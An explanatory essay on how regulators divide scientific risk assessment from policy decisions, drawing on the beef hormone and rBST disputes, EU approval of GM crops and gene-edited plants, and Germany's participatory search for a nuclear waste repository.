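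The United States and Canada complained, and a WTO panel found against the Community in August 1997. In January 1998, the Appellate Body upheld the main finding, that the Community had not based its ban on a risk assessment. The studies of hormone residues in meat had concluded that five of the hormones were safe if farmers followed good veterinary practice, so they gave little support for a ban. The Community had also submitted evidence that these hormones can cause cancer, including monographs from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, but this evidence did not address residues in meat from treated cattle. There was almost no evidence on MGA, partly because the United States and Canada declined to submit their own assessments, which they called confidential.

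The Community also argued that farmers might misuse the hormones and that inspectors might not detect the misuse. The panel had dismissed this as a matter for risk management. The Appellate Body disagreed, ruling that assessors may examine such dangers because bad practice and weak inspection can harm consumers, just as the substance itself can. However, the Community had not assessed these dangers. The most relevant study it submitted, a 1995 conference paper, offered a framework for analysing such problems but did not investigate any that had occurred.

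Dr Lucier, one of the scientists advising the panel, estimated that about 110,000 of every million women in the United States, Canada and Europe would develop breast cancer, and that one of those cases would be due to eating meat from cattle treated with oestrogens as prescribed. The Appellate Body noted in a footnote that this could mean up to 371 cases in the European Union, which had 371 million inhabitants. The estimate covered only women, so about half that number would be closer. The Appellate Body gave Lucier's opinion little weight because he had not studied residues in meat himself.

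The Appellate Body did not find that the hormones were safe. It rejected several of the panel's stricter requirements. A government need not show that a risk exceeds a minimum size, need not carry out the assessment itself, and may rely on a minority of scientists if they are qualified and respected. The Appellate Body held that risk assessment may go beyond what laboratories can measure, because the risk that matters is the one in "the real world where people live and work and die". It also found no basis in the agreement for the panel's strict separation of risk assessment from risk management. Millstone and colleagues infer from the rulings that a country may aim for zero risk if it does so consistently and without discrimination.

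These parts of the ruling are not technocratic. They require a ban to have a rational relationship to a risk assessment, but several different policies may meet that test for the same assessment. However, Peel (2004) observes in *Risk Regulation Under the WTO SPS Agreement* that WTO adjudicators keep returning to the views of scientists, whereas American and European courts usually defer to regulators who balance science against social considerations. She attributes this to the lack of shared values in an international trading system, which leads adjudicators to use science as the default. They therefore use science to settle questions of value, even though its authority depends on its claim to be free of values.

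The hormone case partly supports Peel. The adjudicators had to judge how specific the evidence must be, which is a framing assumption. They also examined only the evidence for restricting the hormones, because nobody had challenged the decision to approve them. A senior American official told Millstone's team, "We assume that naturally occurring hormones are safe", and acknowledged that the regulators did not evaluate them. A trade dispute over a ban gives nobody a reason to test that assumption. But the Community could have met the main objection by commissioning a study of the right risk, and would still have been free to decide how much of that risk to tolerate.

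### How the dispute ended

The Community kept its ban, and the United States and Canada retaliated in 1999 with extra duties on European exports. The European Union revised the ban in 2003 and claimed that the new version complied with the ruling. The United States disagreed and kept the duties, so the dispute went back to the WTO.

The Appellate Body's second ruling, in October 2008, neither condemned nor cleared the EU's revised ban, so both sides could claim success. According to The Cattle Site's *WTO Dispute on Hormone-treated Meat* (2008), the EU welcomed the reversal of a panel's findings against the ban. Drovers' *WTO vindicates sanctions in the EU-hormone dispute* quotes the US Trade Representative, Susan Schwab, as stressing that a country must do more than claim compliance to have sanctions lifted.

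Negotiators then settled the dispute with a trade deal in 2009. The EU agreed to admit a duty-free quota of high-quality beef from untreated cattle, and the United States agreed to reduce its sanctions in stages. Europeans kept their ban and American ranchers gained a market for hormone-free beef, without either government having to accept the other's science.

### Why the assessors reached different answers

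Millstone and colleagues attribute the lasting disagreement to the different questions that each side's assessors addressed. American regulators started from the hormones that cattle and people produce naturally and, in effect, asked whether treated meat added much to an exposure they already regarded as harmless. They reasoned that the growth hormones were chemically similar to the natural ones, that treated and ordinary meat contained similar residues, and that people took in more hormones from other natural foods. They also pointed out that farmers had used the hormones more widely since the early 1970s without any visible effect on American public health statistics.

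By the late 1990s, European assessors were asking whether the exposure was harmless, and for whom. They wanted a wider range of studies and paid particular attention to pregnant women and children before puberty. They also began to consider what happens to the hormones that cattle excrete into the environment. In 1999, a committee advising the Commission noted that breast and prostate cancer were about 20% more common in the United States than in the EU, and that most of these tumours depend on hormones.

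The two questions can have different correct answers. An extra dose that is trivial beside an adult's own hormones may matter more for a child, whose body produces far less. The population statistics are weak evidence for either side. Americans and Europeans differ in diet, body weight and cancer screening, so a higher American cancer rate does not show that the hormones cause cancer. The lack of a visible trend in American health data does not show that they are safe either, because an effect as small as the one Lucier estimated would not be detectable in national figures.

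Different questions help to explain why the dispute lasted, but not why it started. In the early 1980s, and again in 1995, European reviewers reached the same conclusion as the Americans. The original conflict was between European ministers and their own experts, and most of the wider questions came after the ban. A sceptic might add that the Europeans widened their questions because they needed a better justification for the existing ban.

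### The defence of the technocratic style

Such suspicions are one reason to prefer decisions by experts, and consistency is another. Stephen Breyer, an American judge who later joined the Supreme Court, argued in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) that regulators spend huge sums removing the last traces of small risks while neglecting larger ones. He blamed a cycle in which public alarm, legislators' reactions and technical uncertainty reinforce one another. He proposed that a small group of experienced civil servants, partly protected from political pressure, set priorities across agencies.

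The legal scholar Cass Sunstein added a psychological argument in *Laws of Fear* (2005). People tend to judge a danger by how easily an example comes to mind, and when their emotions are strong they may ignore how unlikely it is. A government that simply follows public opinion may therefore protect people from a small but vivid risk and neglect a larger one that gets less attention. Sunstein wants governments to respond to citizens' considered values but not to their factual mistakes.

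The hormone dispute partly supports this argument. Lucier thought that perhaps several thousand of the 110,000 breast cancers were related to oestrogens from all outside sources, including eggs, plants and fungi, compared with one case from treated meat. A government that bans this small source and tolerates the rest should explain why to its citizens. It could argue that people may reasonably object more to a risk that a producer adds for profit than to one that has always been in their food, but it would have to say so openly and apply the same principle to other additives.

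Expert judgement may also expose disguised protectionism. A government that wants to shield its farmers from foreign competition can claim to be protecting public health, but this is harder if it must produce evidence. A Commission official told Millstone's team that precaution served as "a fig leaf to justify bans". The WTO panel found that the Community had set its levels of protection arbitrarily, in a way that resulted in discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade, but the Appellate Body reversed this finding. The ban also applied to European farmers, which weakens the accusation but does not refute it, because a rule that applies to everyone can still suit one side's producers better.

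These are good reasons to demand evidence and consistency, but they do not show that evidence can determine the policy. If the evidence on a hormone is uncertain, officials might ban it, restrict it, or permit it and monitor the results. The best option depends on how bad it would be to ban a safe product compared with permitting a harmful one. Experts who treat the absence of evidence as a sign of safety have already made that comparison. Advisers told Millstone and colleagues that their committees were more likely to scrutinise a study that seemed to find a risk than one that found none. One said that official scientists regard a false alarm as a worse failing than a missed danger, while a precautionary approach reverses that ranking. Either ranking can be reasonable, but it cannot be derived from the data.

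The technocratic style also gives officials an incentive to understate uncertainty. If they justify a decision by science alone, admitting that the science is inconclusive undermines the decision. Millstone and colleagues suggest this may be why the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) denied that significant uncertainties about rBST remained, although independent experts had repeatedly questioned its safety.

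Breyer's and Sunstein's arguments support better assessment more convincingly than they support leaving the whole decision to assessors. Officials who work in a decisionist or transparent style can also compare risks, correct factual errors and explain their priorities.

### The milk hormone and the wider question

rBST is a genetically engineered version of bovine somatotropin, a hormone that cows produce naturally. Regular doses raise a cow's milk yield but also make mastitis, a painful inflammation of the udder, more common. The FDA and the UN agencies' expert committee both acknowledged this effect, but they considered only the health of people who consumed the milk. American officials later described the mastitis as an animal welfare problem that farmers could reduce by managing their herds better, so they did not count it as a health risk.

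The European Commission gave its scientists a broader task. It asked its veterinary public health committee to assess "direct and indirect adverse effects on public health" from using the hormone "under normal conditions". It asked another committee to report on mastitis and other disorders in dairy cows and other aspects of their welfare.

The word "indirect" matters because farmers usually treat mastitis with antibiotics, which can leave residues in the milk. An assessor would miss this by considering only the hormone, or by assuming that every farmer follows the rules on antibiotics. The FDA tested milk for residues of only four of the 82 animal drugs in common use, according to a 1992 report for the US General Accounting Office. The hormone might also affect the concentration of IGF-1, a growth factor, in milk. A senior American official saw no reason to think that the extra IGF-1 was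 more potent than the kind the human body makes, but critics replied that nobody had tested this assumption.

Both committees reported in March 1999. The public health committee found evidence of a possible hazard but could not reliably estimate how likely or severe the harm might be. Millstone and colleagues thought this might have supported a temporary ban while researchers gathered more data, but almost certainly not a permanent one. The animal welfare committee was much firmer, concluding that the hormone caused "substantially and very significantly poorer welfare", with more foot disorders, mastitis and reproductive problems, and that these additional problems would not occur without it. European policymakers used this conclusion to ban rBST indefinitely.

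The case is close to the transparent style because accountable officials set the scope in writing before the scientists began. Deciding that a cow's suffering counts as a harm is a value judgement, and the Commission made it openly. But the match is only partial. The Commission already had a moratorium on the hormone, so it was not considering the question afresh, and Millstone and colleagues describe no consultation with farmers, consumers or manufacturers about what the committees should examine.

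Better questions may have helped keep the Commission out of trouble at the WTO. Many people whom Millstone's team consulted believed that it had learned from its defeat over beef. Another possible reason is that the EU banned the use of rBST on its own farms but continued to admit milk and dairy products from treated cows, so American dairy exporters had much less to complain about than the beef producers. This exception fits poorly with the reason for the ban, since European consumers could still buy the products of a practice that their governments considered cruel.

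### How the Codex rule works

The European Commission's instructions on rBST were an example of risk assessment policy, although Codex introduced the term only in 2001. Hartley and Pearce's *Risk assessment policy as regulatory science* quotes a Codex definition that calls for "documented guidelines", so an unwritten understanding between officials and scientists would not qualify.

For a new milk hormone, the rule would work roughly like this. Officials would first consult the assessors and everyone with an interest, such as consumers, farmers, manufacturers and animal welfare groups. They would then give the scientists a mandate, which Codex says should be as clear as possible, naming the effects to examine and the kinds of evidence to consider. The scientists would carry out the assessment and draw their own conclusions. If necessary, officials could ask them how the risk would change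 under different measures, such as a ban or use under veterinary supervision. Officials would decide which measure to adopt only after these steps.

Millstone (2010), in *Technology Assessment Policies*, distinguishes three kinds of guidance that such a mandate may contain. Substantive guidance determines which effects and evidence are in scope, for example whether mastitis counts. Procedural guidance covers how the committee works, including whether it meets in public and whether it must report disagreements among its members. Interpretative guidance covers what the data mean, for example how much evidence is enough to call a substance safe or to call it a carcinogen. Many regulators already give some substantive guidance by publishing a list of the minimum data they require.

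In 2007, the member governments of Codex accepted matching provisions for their own food safety authorities. Practice has been slower to change. In 2008, Millstone and a partly new team published *Risk-assessment policies*, which examined Codex and authorities in the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and Argentina. They concluded that every authority has a risk assessment policy and can choose only whether to state it openly or leave it implicit. As Millstone summarises the results, officials everywhere gave some explicit guidance, but none covered all three kinds. The scientists settled many of the remaining issues themselves, often presenting policy judgements as purely scientific ones.

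WHO's *Paper by Millstone et al. (2008)* (2009) disputes parts of the study's account of the UN agencies' expert committee on food additives, including how that committee had worked with the Codex committee on veterinary drug residues. The dispute does not affect the broader finding about national authorities, but it is a reminder that outsiders can misread how a committee receives its instructions.

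Hartley and Pearce describe a gap between the Codex rule and EU practice. At the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), panels of independent scientists write guidance on how to assess particular kinds of product, including what an assessment must cover, and publish it as scientific opinion. EFSA often consults the public on the drafts but disregards comments on policy, as it announced in its 2012 consultation on genetically modified animals. Hartley and Pearce accept that EFSA cannot decide policy, because its responsibilities are risk assessment and communication. Under the Codex rule, the Commission should therefore set the framing assumptions, and the public should be able to question them.

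### Can officials foresee the right questions?

Officials who set the questions need to know what might go wrong, but that is often what they want scientists to tell them. The hormone disputes are not encouraging on this point. European assessments in the early 1990s did not cover what happens to hormones after cattle excrete them, and assessors did not pay specific attention to pregnant women and young children until later in the decade.

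Sometimes the missing question is simply whether people are following the rules. Until 1995, the committee advising the British government on mad cow disease regarded the risk of eating beef as acceptably low, assuming that the industry was fully obeying the rules on cattle offal. It changed its advice when it learned otherwise. Asking about compliance would have required no special knowledge of the disease. According to Millstone and colleagues, France's new food safety agency later decided to assume imperfect compliance, especially for microbes in food, and added a safety factor to allow for it.

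The Codex requirement to consult widely helps, because a farmer or vet may know about a problem that has not occurred to an official. Broad wording also helps, because the Commission did not have to list every way rBST might affect milk drinkers when "indirect" effects could include some it had not thought of.

An early omission can be hard to correct, however. When Millstone and colleagues compared how much evidence authorities required, the only consistent pattern they found was that changing a policy usually took more evidence than continuing it. One adviser said that banning a product probably takes stronger evidence than permitting it did, because committees assume that earlier judgements were sound. Companies also have little reason to run further safety studies once they have approval. Officials should therefore decide in advance when they will reopen the assessment and who will collect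 the data in the meantime.

The technocratic style has the same difficulty. Scientists who frame their own assessments can also overlook things, and outsiders may find it harder to notice an omission if nobody wrote down what the committee set out to examine.

### Can officials choose questions to get the answer they want?

A critic of the transparent style could argue from the rBST case that the Commission kept adding questions until one of them produced a ban. The Commission already opposed the hormone. American regulators and the UN agencies' experts had acknowledged the increase in mastitis years earlier, so anyone who asked about the welfare of treated cows could predict much of the answer. When the evidence on human health proved too weak for a permanent ban, the Commission could use the welfare evidence instead.

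The facts also allow a reading more favourable to the Commission. It did not control the conclusions, and its public health committee reached one that was inconvenient for it. The welfare findings were relevant whether or not the Commission welcomed them, since the hormone did harm cows. The narrower American scope influenced the result just as much, but in favour of the product's supporters. The FDA made approval easier by leaving mastitis out, and the later decision to call it a matter of herd management kept it out of the health assessment.

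The transparent style offers a better chance of catching the manipulation. A written mandate lets a manufacturer, a farmer or a foreign government ask why officials included the question. This safeguard is weak if officials publish the mandate only with the finished report, because by then critics are also arguing against a result. It works better if consultation comes first, which Codex requires but the Commission apparently did not arrange for rBST.

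Critics can use the technocrats' demand for consistency as a further check on whether officials have framed a question honestly. Officials who have done so should be willing to ask the same question about similar products, including those they like. If the Commission considers mastitis a sufficient reason to ban a hormone that raises milk yields, it should also ask how much mastitis results from breeding and feeding cows for higher yields.

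## Genetically modified crops in the European Union: experts assess, officials decide

In the European Union, scientists at EFSA, the EU's food safety authority, first assess the risks of a genetically modified (GM) crop, and then the European Commission and the member states' governments decide whether to allow it. This is the decisionist style as officials described it to Millstone's team. It has worked poorly for GM crops. The scientists usually find a crop safe, but the governments fail to agree, so the Commission has to decide without their support.

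According to *Introductory Overview*, the opening chapter of a book on how legal systems regulate genetically modified crops, it is still uncertain whether some of the crops' suspected harms exist at all, such as damage to ecosystems from genes that spread to other plants. People also disagree about what kind of farming they want and about the power of the companies that own the patents. In Renn's terms the risks are both uncertain and ambiguous, so his framework would involve the public in the decision. The EU instead mainly divided the work between scientists and officials.

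### What the Red Book separated

The best-known statement of the decisionist style is the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known as the Red Book. The US Congress requested the report after years of bitter disputes over substances such as saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde. Congress wanted to know whether to separate risk assessment from regulation, whether one organisation should assess risks for every agency, and whether all agencies should follow the same guidelines.

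The committee wanted agencies to keep risk assessment distinct from risk management, in which officials also consider engineering data and social, economic and political concerns. It reasoned that an official's wish to regulate a substance or leave it alone can influence the assessment. Assessors might choose cautious assumptions for chemicals that the agency wants to restrict and less cautious ones for the rest.

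The committee acknowledged that values can influence risk assessment. Assessors constantly have to fill gaps in the evidence, and their choice of method can greatly change the result. In one example, scientists used three mathematical models to estimate the dose of a nitrosamine, a cancer-causing compound, that would give cancer to one rat in a million. Two models gave 0.03 and 0.04 parts per billion, but the third gave 2.7, 90 times the lowest estimate. When the science does not favour one model, an assessor may choose one because it is more cautious, and the committee considered this a policy choice even when a scientist makes it.

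The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy" well before Codex adopted the term. It recommended written guidelines that would settle many of these choices in advance, for every chemical and every agency, while allowing exceptions for unusual evidence. Each assessment would also explain why the assessors chose one method over another. The Red Book is therefore closer to the transparent style than its reputation suggests. The main difference from that style is that an independent scientific board would draft the guidelines, although the agencies would adopt them.

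The committee also did not want to move assessment to a separate organisation. It found no clear evidence that one administrative structure worked better than another, and it feared that separate assessors would respond more slowly to regulators' needs. It thought the basic problem was a lack of data, which reorganisation could not fix, and that even much better assessments would not end the controversies.

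### Why the EU created a separate assessor

In 1997 the European Commission moved its scientific committees away from the departments that wrote the corresponding laws. Levidow and Carr (2007), in *Europeanising advisory expertise*, trace this to the food scandals of the 1990s, above all mad cow disease, which discredited both national and European experts. Leading committee members complained in 1999 that the assessors now heard almost nothing from the people who knew which control measures were practical. The Red Book had advised against such a separation and had warned that it could disrupt this kind of communication.

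GM crops were also causing a crisis. In June 1999 many national authorities declared that they would consider no more applications until the EU had stricter rules on labelling, traceability and risk assessment. The EU tightened its law in 2001 and then made the new European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) responsible for assessing GM products. EFSA's panel on genetically modified organisms began work in 2003. David Byrne, the commissioner responsible, predicted that EFSA's reputation would end the competition between national scientific authorities.

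### One maize, from application to deadlock

Maize 1507 shows how the procedure works. It produces a protein that kills certain caterpillars, including the European corn borer, and it tolerates the herbicide glufosinate. In 2001 the American seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred applied through Spain for permission to have it grown in the EU. Other countries objected, so the question went to EFSA, which gave a favourable opinion in January 2005.

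After EFSA gives its opinion, the Commission drafts a decision and representatives of the member states vote on it. A qualified majority, a large majority that takes account of each country's size, can approve or reject the draft. If the governments reach neither result, they vote again at a higher level, in the Council of Ministers for older cases and in an appeal committee for newer ones. If they are still deadlocked, the decision returns to the Commission.

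The Commission hesitated at the drafting stage. In 2007 the environment commissioner, Stavros Dimas, prepared a refusal, citing new studies of possible harm to butterflies and other insects. His colleagues did not adopt it, and in 2008 they sent the studies to EFSA, which saw no reason to change its opinion. In February 2009 the Commission proposed approval to the national representatives, who did not reach a qualified majority. It then took no further action, and Pioneer sued. In September 2013 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act by not sending the proposal on to the Council.

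When ministers discussed the maize on 11 February 2014, 19 of the 28 governments opposed it, five supported it and four intended to abstain. The 19 opponents held 210 of the 352 weighted votes but needed 260 to reject the proposal. Because they fell short, the rules then in force required the Commission to approve the maize, but it did not. It asked the governments again in 2017, and they deadlocked twice more.

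The Commission had already allowed imports of the same maize, for animal feed in 2005 and for human food in 2006. Growing it in Europe raised ecological questions that importing it did not, but cultivation was also more visible and mattered more to farmers. The scientific opinion was favourable in both cases, so it cannot explain why the Commission treated imports and cultivation differently.

### Where values entered the assessment

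Levidow and Carr studied how EFSA's panel handled GM products from 2003 to 2005. They analysed official documents, interviewed about 20 regulators, expert advisers, company representatives and campaigners at EU level, and used studies of seven countries as background. The interviews are a good source on how the participants reasoned, but they cover few people and an unusually contentious subject. Levidow had also worked on the study that introduced the transparent model, so their findings are not fully independent support for it. Their examples are still specific enough to judge on their merits.

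One example is a disagreement over which effects count. Oilseed rape that spills from lorries during import can grow wild, pass its genes to related plants and perhaps lead people to spray more herbicide. Some national authorities wanted importers to prevent and monitor spillage. EFSA's panel saw no grounds for concern, because permission to import the seed would not be permission to grow it. Permission determines what people may legally plant, but spilled seed can sprout regardless. The panel was therefore assuming either that spillage would be negligible or that its consequences did not count as harm.

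Antibiotic resistance raised a more direct conflict of values. Genetic engineers often add a gene for resistance to an antibiotic to identify the cells they have successfully modified. Such a gene might spread to dangerous bacteria and make the antibiotic less useful to doctors. The panel advised permitting the most commonly used of these genes and banning others, and it took into account that engineers had few alternatives. This may have been a sensible compromise, but it required the panel to decide which antibiotics it was acceptable to put at risk for the convenience of plant breeders, and toxicologists and geneticists have no special authority over that question.

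The assessment of a GM crop also depends on what it is compared with. EFSA's panel usually concluded that a GM product was as safe as its conventional counterpart, which makes existing agriculture the standard. In large British field trials published in 2003, for example, researchers counted weeds and insects in fields of herbicide-tolerant GM crops and in conventional fields. The GM beet and oilseed rape supported less wildlife than the conventional crops, but the GM maize supported more. However, most of the conventional maize had been treated with atrazine or similar weedkillers, which the EU was about to withdraw. A later analysis found that the GM maize would still have an advantage without them, but a smaller one. Organic fields would have been a tougher comparison. Research can establish how a crop performs in each comparison, but not which comparison should be used to decide whether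 the crop is acceptable.

Finally, the panel had to decide how much evidence was enough. Levidow and Carr found that the panel questioned the methods of studies suggesting a risk far more often than those of studies suggesting safety. National authorities, by contrast, increasingly criticised the companies' routine safety tests as poor or unsuitable. Panel members told the researchers that they accepted "reasonable" requests for more data and refused those that would burden companies or cause unreasonable delay. Delay and expense are legitimate concerns, but they are matters for risk management.

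The panel's uneven scrutiny can be defended. If many studies find no effect and one does, the exception is more likely than usual to be a mistake, and a good scientist will examine it closely. This defence works only if the other studies could have detected the effect, which the national authorities often doubted.

The panel also wrote little about uncertainty in its opinions. EU guidelines required assessors to describe the overall uncertainty for each risk they identified, but the panel usually identified no risk and so had nothing to describe. Readers therefore could not tell whether scientists had studied a crop thoroughly or knew little about it. In 2004, after a public consultation, EFSA asked companies to explain the uncertainties in their data and assumptions.

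EFSA handled one of these value judgements better in its later work on maize 1507. In 2011 the panel concluded that the maize's pollen could harm the caterpillars of very sensitive butterflies and moths where farmers grew it intensively, and recommended measures to reduce their exposure. In a further opinion in 2012 it estimated how many caterpillars would die under different conditions and measures, so that risk managers could decide how many deaths were acceptable under their own conservation goals and choose the protection to match.

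### What the political stage could settle

Voting did not resolve the disagreements that remained after the assessment. Levidow and Carr report that in 2004 and 2005, whenever the Commission proposed to approve a GM product, few member states supported it and many voted against. The Commission often approved the product anyway, citing EFSA's favourable advice. By early 2006 governments were publicly attacking the procedure, and even Britain, which usually voted for GM products, wanted EFSA to argue its opinions more robustly.

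A vote on a crop also reduced very different objections to a single yes or no. One government might doubt the evidence on butterflies, another might want to protect its organic farmers, and a third might face hostile voters. A country that wanted to ban a crop after EU approval had to claim new evidence of a danger to health or the environment, even if it really objected to the kind of agriculture the crop represented. This gave governments a reason to present political objections as scientific ones, and some of the Commission staff and advisers whom Levidow and Carr interviewed accused them of doing so.

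In 2015, Directive 2015/412 allowed EU governments to be more open about their reasons for opposing a GM crop. They can prohibit or restrict its cultivation in all or part of their territory for reasons such as land use, agricultural policy or socio-economic effects, as long as these don't conflict with EFSA's environmental risk assessment. A government can also ask the company to leave its territory out of the application. By the first deadline, in October 2015, 17 countries and four regions (Wallonia, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland) had used the new rules to exclude their whole territory.

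The opt-out is the EU's most successful use of the decisionist style for GM crops. It lets governments accept the same assessment and reach different decisions, as the style is meant to allow. But it works only where countries can act independently. It does not cover imports, since a national ban on products that are legal elsewhere in the EU would divide the single market. Pollen and seeds also cross borders, so a country that allows a crop imposes some of the consequences on neighbours that do not. The opt-out also leaves the EU-wide vote in place, although a government that can keep a crop off its own fields has less reason to block it for everyone.

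### The new rules for gene-edited plants

The EU has since removed some plants from this procedure. Regulation 2026/1388, adopted on 17 June 2026, covers plants made with "new genomic techniques" such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, 2026). These techniques can make small, targeted changes to a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species. The regulation came into force on 16 July 2026 (Mondaq, *EU Regulation On Gene-edited Plants Enters Into Force*, 2026), but most of it will apply only from 17 July 2028.

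The law creates two categories. An NGT-1 plant has a limited number and type of genetic changes that could also have arisen through conventional breeding. Once authorities verify this, they will treat it largely like any other plant, without the risk assessment and authorisation that GM crops need. Its seeds will carry a label, but food made from it generally will not. An NGT-2 plant has more extensive changes and stays under the GM rules. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels, bans in organic production* reports that governments will still be able to prohibit the cultivation of NGT-2 plants. That right is part of the GM rules, so it does not cover NGT-1 plants.

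For NGT-1 plants, legislators have therefore answered a question that used to arise in EFSA's assessments. They chose conventional breeding as the comparison and decided that a plant that meets the criteria needs no further examination as a GM crop. Elected politicians made this choice openly and in advance, as the transparent style recommends. But this framing replaces the assessment of each plant instead of guiding it, so a mistake in the criteria would affect every plant that qualifies. *Introductory Overview*, written before the reform, lists unintended mutations and the combined effect of many small changes among the remaining scientific uncertainties.

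The criteria also reflect more than genetics. At the European Parliament's request, plants that tolerate herbicides cannot qualify as NGT-1, even if the same change could have occurred through ordinary breeding. The obvious reason is concern about how farmers would use such plants, an issue that EFSA's opinions had tended to leave out. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category, although they may use conventionally bred plants with similar genetic changes. These exceptions are hard to justify on safety grounds alone, but they make sense as compromises over what kind of farming the EU should encourage.

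### Does separation make officials answerable?

The case for the decisionist style is strong where politicians have an interest in the scientific result. If a minister who wants to approve a crop also supervises its assessment, the public cannot know whether the scientists called it safe because of the evidence or because the minister wanted them to. Separating the assessment from the decision removes some of that suspicion. The maize 1507 case offers some support, since EFSA's panel kept its overall conclusion when a commissioner wanted to refuse the crop, and later reported a risk to butterflies that was inconvenient for the applicant.

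Separating assessment from decision should also make clear who is responsible, as in Weber's version of the style, so that officials cannot blame the evidence for their own choices. Pioneer could win in court because the law specified who had to act next. If scientists, officials and campaigners had shared every step, it might have been harder to show who was causing the delay.

EFSA's expert panel served as a shield against politics, but it had a political side itself. Levidow and Carr found that some members had publicly expressed favourable views of biotechnology, while none were known for challenging safety claims about GM products. According to the EFSA insiders they interviewed, the selection also favoured scientists who were willing to reach a consensus. One panel member said that "it is important to show 100% agreement within the Panel", because a minority opinion might lead the public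 to think there was a question about safety. Sometimes there were such questions, and officials needed to know about them.

Critics also charge that officials use EFSA to avoid responsibility for their decisions, and the approvals of 2004 and 2005 support this charge. The Commission overrode most governments and cited the scientists, and another panel member compared EFSA to a high court whose opinions made it difficult for countries to return to their own assessments. The decision on Dimas's draft looks similar, because his colleagues responded to a dispute about how cautious to be by asking for more scientific advice. In April 2006 the Commission announced that it would add its own safety measures in some cases, but most of its other proposals asked EFSA to explain itself better or to resolve its differences with national scientists.

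The 2003 regulation on GM food and feed allows the Commission to consider "other legitimate factors" besides EFSA's opinion, and to depart from the opinion if it explains why. The Commission could therefore have refused a product because most governments did not want it, and defended that decision in public and, if necessary, in court. Officials who hid behind EFSA's opinion instead of exercising the responsibility that the decisionist style gave them are partly at fault.

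National governments could also avoid blame by abstaining, which offended neither their farmers nor their environmentalists and left the Commission to decide and be blamed instead. Jean-Claude Juncker, then the Commission's president, complained about this pattern in 2016, during the dispute over the weedkiller glyphosate. Voters would also have had trouble holding their governments to account for these votes, since Levidow and Carr had to cite a table compiled by the campaign group Friends of the Earth Europe to show how each country voted in 2004 and 2005.

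Better officials would solve only part of the problem. When an opinion combines scientific findings with judgements about antibiotics, spillage and the cost of further tests, an official who disagrees with one of those judgements appears to be rejecting the science. Levidow and Carr suggest including a wider range of experts to make disagreements and value judgements visible, but concede that this could make it harder to present the advice as objective and to agree on common standards. A simpler improvement is to ask the scientists for several options instead of one recommendation, so that officials have to choose between levels of protection and give their own reasons. Participants in EFSA's work proposed this in a 2004 survey, and the 2012 opinion on maize 1507 came close to it.

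## Germany's search for a nuclear waste site: deciding with the public

In the late 1970s, German politicians chose a burial site for highly radioactive waste with little regard for environmental objections. Almost forty years later, the country still had no repository. It then started again with a commission of scientists, politicians and social groups, whose proposals parliament turned into law in 2017. The new search is largely pluralistic, although parliament makes the final decision. The commission reached unusually broad agreement on how to choose a site, but nobody knows yet whether that agreement will hold once the authorities name the regions that may have to accept the waste.

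### Why Germany gave up on Gorleben

The original choice was a salt dome under Gorleben, a village in Lower Saxony near what was then the border with East Germany. According to Krick (2021), in *Dealing with the epistemic-democratic tension in policy-making*, energy companies spent billions exploring the dome, while environmental groups, anti-nuclear campaigners and the Green party disputed its suitability.

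Better expertise did not end the conflict. In 2002 AkEnd, a committee of natural and social scientists, proposed criteria for a new search, but politicians at the time did not adopt them. Although other scientists respected AkEnd's work, none of the feuding camps had a seat on the committee, so none had committed itself to the result.

In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, parliament voted to close Germany's nuclear plants. This probably made agreement easier, because opponents of nuclear power no longer had to fear that a repository would help keep the reactors running. A 2013 law restarted the search and created a commission to propose the rules. The commission was to start from a "white map", neither excluding nor favouring Gorleben in advance.

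### Who sat on the commission and how it voted

The commission worked from April 2014 to July 2016. The two chambers of parliament jointly chose its 34 members. A Social Democrat and a Christian Democrat, neither of whom held office at the time, took turns chairing it. Eight members came from the parties in the Bundestag, the directly elected chamber, eight from state governments, eight from science and eight from social groups. The law divided the social groups' seats equally among environmental associations, churches, industry and trade unions.

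In the commission's last reading of each disputed point, only the scientists and the representatives of social groups could vote. The politicians could vote in earlier readings. Members aimed for consensus, but they could decide a point by a two-thirds majority, and those who lost could publish a dissenting opinion. Of the 16 voting members, 15 supported the report as a whole. The commission announced this as a consensus, although the representative of BUND, Germany's largest environmental association, did not support the report and was one of the members whose support mattered most.

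Consultants organised a citizens' dialogue, workshops for young adults and for regions that might be affected, and a conference on the draft report. At least two commission members were supposed to attend each event and report back. The consultants then listed every recommendation in tables, with its origin and the support it had received. The commission used these tables in its discussions and explained in its report how it had dealt with the main points, but it did not have to follow the recommendations.

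Some attempts to involve the public failed. Civil servants at first checked every post in an online forum before publishing it. The checks stopped after participants objected, but trolls then took over and the administrators closed the forum. The anti-nuclear movement refused the seat it was offered, although some of its members came to the public conference and the commission analysed its published statements.

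### What the site selection law requires

Parliament changed the commission's proposals very little, and only the party Die Linke voted against the revised law. Krick quotes one conservative member as saying, "Rarely is there so much agreement in this house as today".

The law requires a three-phase search for the site in Germany that offers the best possible safety for a million years. In the first phase, a state-owned company, the Bundesgesellschaft für Endlagerung (BGE), uses existing geological data to narrow the whole country down to a few regions. In the second, it explores these regions from the surface, partly by drilling. In the third, it digs exploratory mines at the most promising sites. A federal office, BASE, supervises the company, checks its proposals and organises public participation. At the end of each phase, parliament decides by passing a law.

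A national citizens' oversight body, the Nationales Begleitgremium, monitors the whole process. Under the 2017 law it has 18 members. The two chambers of parliament elect 12 respected public figures, and the environment minister appoints six citizens nominated through a separate participation process. The body can inspect the authorities' files, commission scientific advice and make recommendations, but it cannot stop a decision.

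BASE will also set up a regional conference in every region that BGE proposes for surface exploration. Registered residents aged 16 or over may join its assembly, which elects a smaller group of citizens, local officials and representatives of social groups. If a conference considers one of BGE's proposals flawed, it can ask BASE once to review it, and BGE must correct any fault that BASE confirms, but no region has a veto. The German process is therefore pluralistic while people develop and check the proposals, but accountable politicians make the decision.

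### The commission and the climate dialogue

Krick compared the commission with a dialogue that the environment ministry held in 2015 and 2016 on Germany's climate action plan for 2050, using 23 interviews, observation of meetings, and documents. Krick judged democratic participation by whether affected people took part or were represented, whether the discussion was fair, and whether it could influence policy. For expertise, the criteria were whether the experts were competent, independent and varied, whether they openly debated all the relevant views, and whether their advice was useful to policymakers and considered sound by other specialists.

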